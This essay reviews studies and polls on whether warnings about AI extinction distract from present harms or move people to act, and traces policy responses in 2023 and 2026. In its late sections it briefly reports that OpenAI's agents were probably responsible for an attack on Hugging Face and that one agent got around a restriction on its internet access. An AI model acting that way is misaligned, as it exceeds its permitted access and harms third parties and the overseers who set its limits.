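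Participants in three groups read five headlines, each with a short introduction. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to human existence, another's were about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

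The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

| What participants rated | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000) | June 2024 (4,800) |
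|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of present harms (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines raised people's worry about extinction by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The lower three rows do not show the clear falls that would be expected if the headlines had distracted people. Only one figure is negative, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger study the next month. In every group, participants still thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

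This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of alarming coverage. The control group read nothing, so the experiments can't separate the effect of reading about extinction from that of reading about AI at all. Simply reading about AI may be why concern about present harms rose in the first study. The paper's title is firmer than its results, which its text describes as mixed. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

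The experiments did not cover officials, for whom distraction is more plausible. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes this gap and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI leave documented harms less visible. Testing that would require counting hearings, staff and grants before and after a wave of warnings.

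### Whether fear moves people to act

People who worry about extinction may not act on that worry. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans messages drawn from a set of 18, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

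Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most population groups. They reached fourth place out of six only among people aged 18 to 24.

The researchers offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay most attention to what they can connect with their own lives. They didn't test any of these in the survey. The first comes from terror management theory, and in 2022 a large replication project failed to reproduce one of that theory's classic findings. The third fits their data on internet searches better. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters of 2023 and rose only in August 2025, after news of a teenager's suicide linked to a chatbot.

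They count *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, among the films that did mobilise the public, which is awkward for their argument. They reply that in 1983 millions of viewers remembered bombed cities. If they are right, warnings about AI might work better after an incident that people could picture.

The method ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still move people. It also records what people say would move them, which may differ from what does. The researchers are campaigners who want to mobilise the public against AI risk, including the risk of extinction. They recommend talking about jobs and children to create demand for rules on AI in general. Critics usually say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but this strategy would use present harms to draw the public towards a cause that began with extinction. The strategy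 may not work, since a law that protects children from chatbots need not slow down anyone who is building a superintelligence.

Research on other dangers gives little support to the idea that fear usually paralyses people. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined experiments on about 27,000 people and found that frightening messages generally changed attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction, more strongly when they also told people what they could do. But many of these messages were about health, where a person can stop smoking or get vaccinated, and few people can do anything so direct about superintelligence.

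Billet nevertheless says in the UBC Psychology release that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. That is hard to reconcile with his own survey, in which people who thought the end was near wanted more action. Perhaps both are true of different people, depending on whether they think action could still succeed.

### What Americans thought in the autumn of 2026

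Pollsters asked about AI and extinction several times in the weeks after Coxon's resignation. About two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). This appears to be the Politico poll on which Landymore (2026) based the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

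In October an ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll found that only 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction. The three results don't conflict, because people can be concerned about a risk, or call it moderate, without calling it high. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in October 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. "Terrified" is therefore too strong for most Americans. After a month of headlines about extinction, they still ranked it below more familiar harms, as the participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had done two years earlier.

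According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same three years of warnings, so the warnings alone can't explain the difference. It may have more to do with who is president, and with President Trump's description of the warnings as a "hoax". In the October poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

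### 2023: warnings without an incident

The first wave of warnings reached governments quickly. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that officials had discussed the subject in the White House and Downing Street. In November Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries signed a declaration that mentioned "catastrophic" harm.

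No AI system had caused a catastrophe before these responses, but ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and governments would have taken more interest in AI after that even if nobody had mentioned extinction. The European Union's AI Act also owes less to the warnings than von der Leyen's speech might suggest, because the Commission had proposed it in April 2021. The clearest practical result of the warnings was probably Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up to test the most advanced models and which still does so under another name.

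Bareis and colleagues see a further sign of influence in Yoshua Bengio's October 2024 appointment to chair a working group on the European code of practice for general-purpose AI. They may be right, but the Commission could easily have chosen him because he is among the best-known AI researchers in the world.

### 2026: warnings and incidents together

Cause and effect are harder to separate in 2026. The *Pacing the Frontier* statement and the Hugging Face attack both came in July, and Coxon resigned on 8 September. Four days later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman had promised to match it.

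Trump rejected the idea within two days. Axios reported on 14 September that he said the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The same day he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Pulse of NH reports that Trump called it a "constitution" with which the companies would police themselves.

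On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the AI industry. On 4 October, according to Gizmodo, Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". The next day the New York City Council heard evidence on AI risk from company witnesses and people who had recently left the industry.

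Some of these responses, including OpenAI's August pause and its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, followed incidents. In September, OpenAI paused training again after an agent got around a restriction on its internet access. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the attack.

The responses to the warnings were mostly promises. Altman made his pledge in response to Amodei's essay, and Trump made his remark about guardrails in response to the public argument that the essay and Coxon's thread had started. The accord also belongs mainly in this group, though its signatories were also considering the summer's incidents. The trade commission's investigation fits neither group well. Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and therefore before Coxon resigned.

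Public warnings may matter as well as incidents. In the seven weeks between OpenAI's discovery that its agents were probably responsible for the attack and Coxon's thread, the visible consequences were mostly inside the companies. The national argument came after the thread. The attack made the warnings more credible, and the warnings gave people a reason to see the attack as more than one company's security failure. Either alone might have achieved little, but nobody can be sure from a single case.

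Public opinion doesn't explain why the accord was voluntary. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. The president who made the agreement had promised not to slow it. Trippenbach and colleagues had suggested a reason the year before. When people ranked AI against other problems, they put it well below war, climate change and unemployment, and politicians can safely ignore a large majority if few of its members will vote on the issue.
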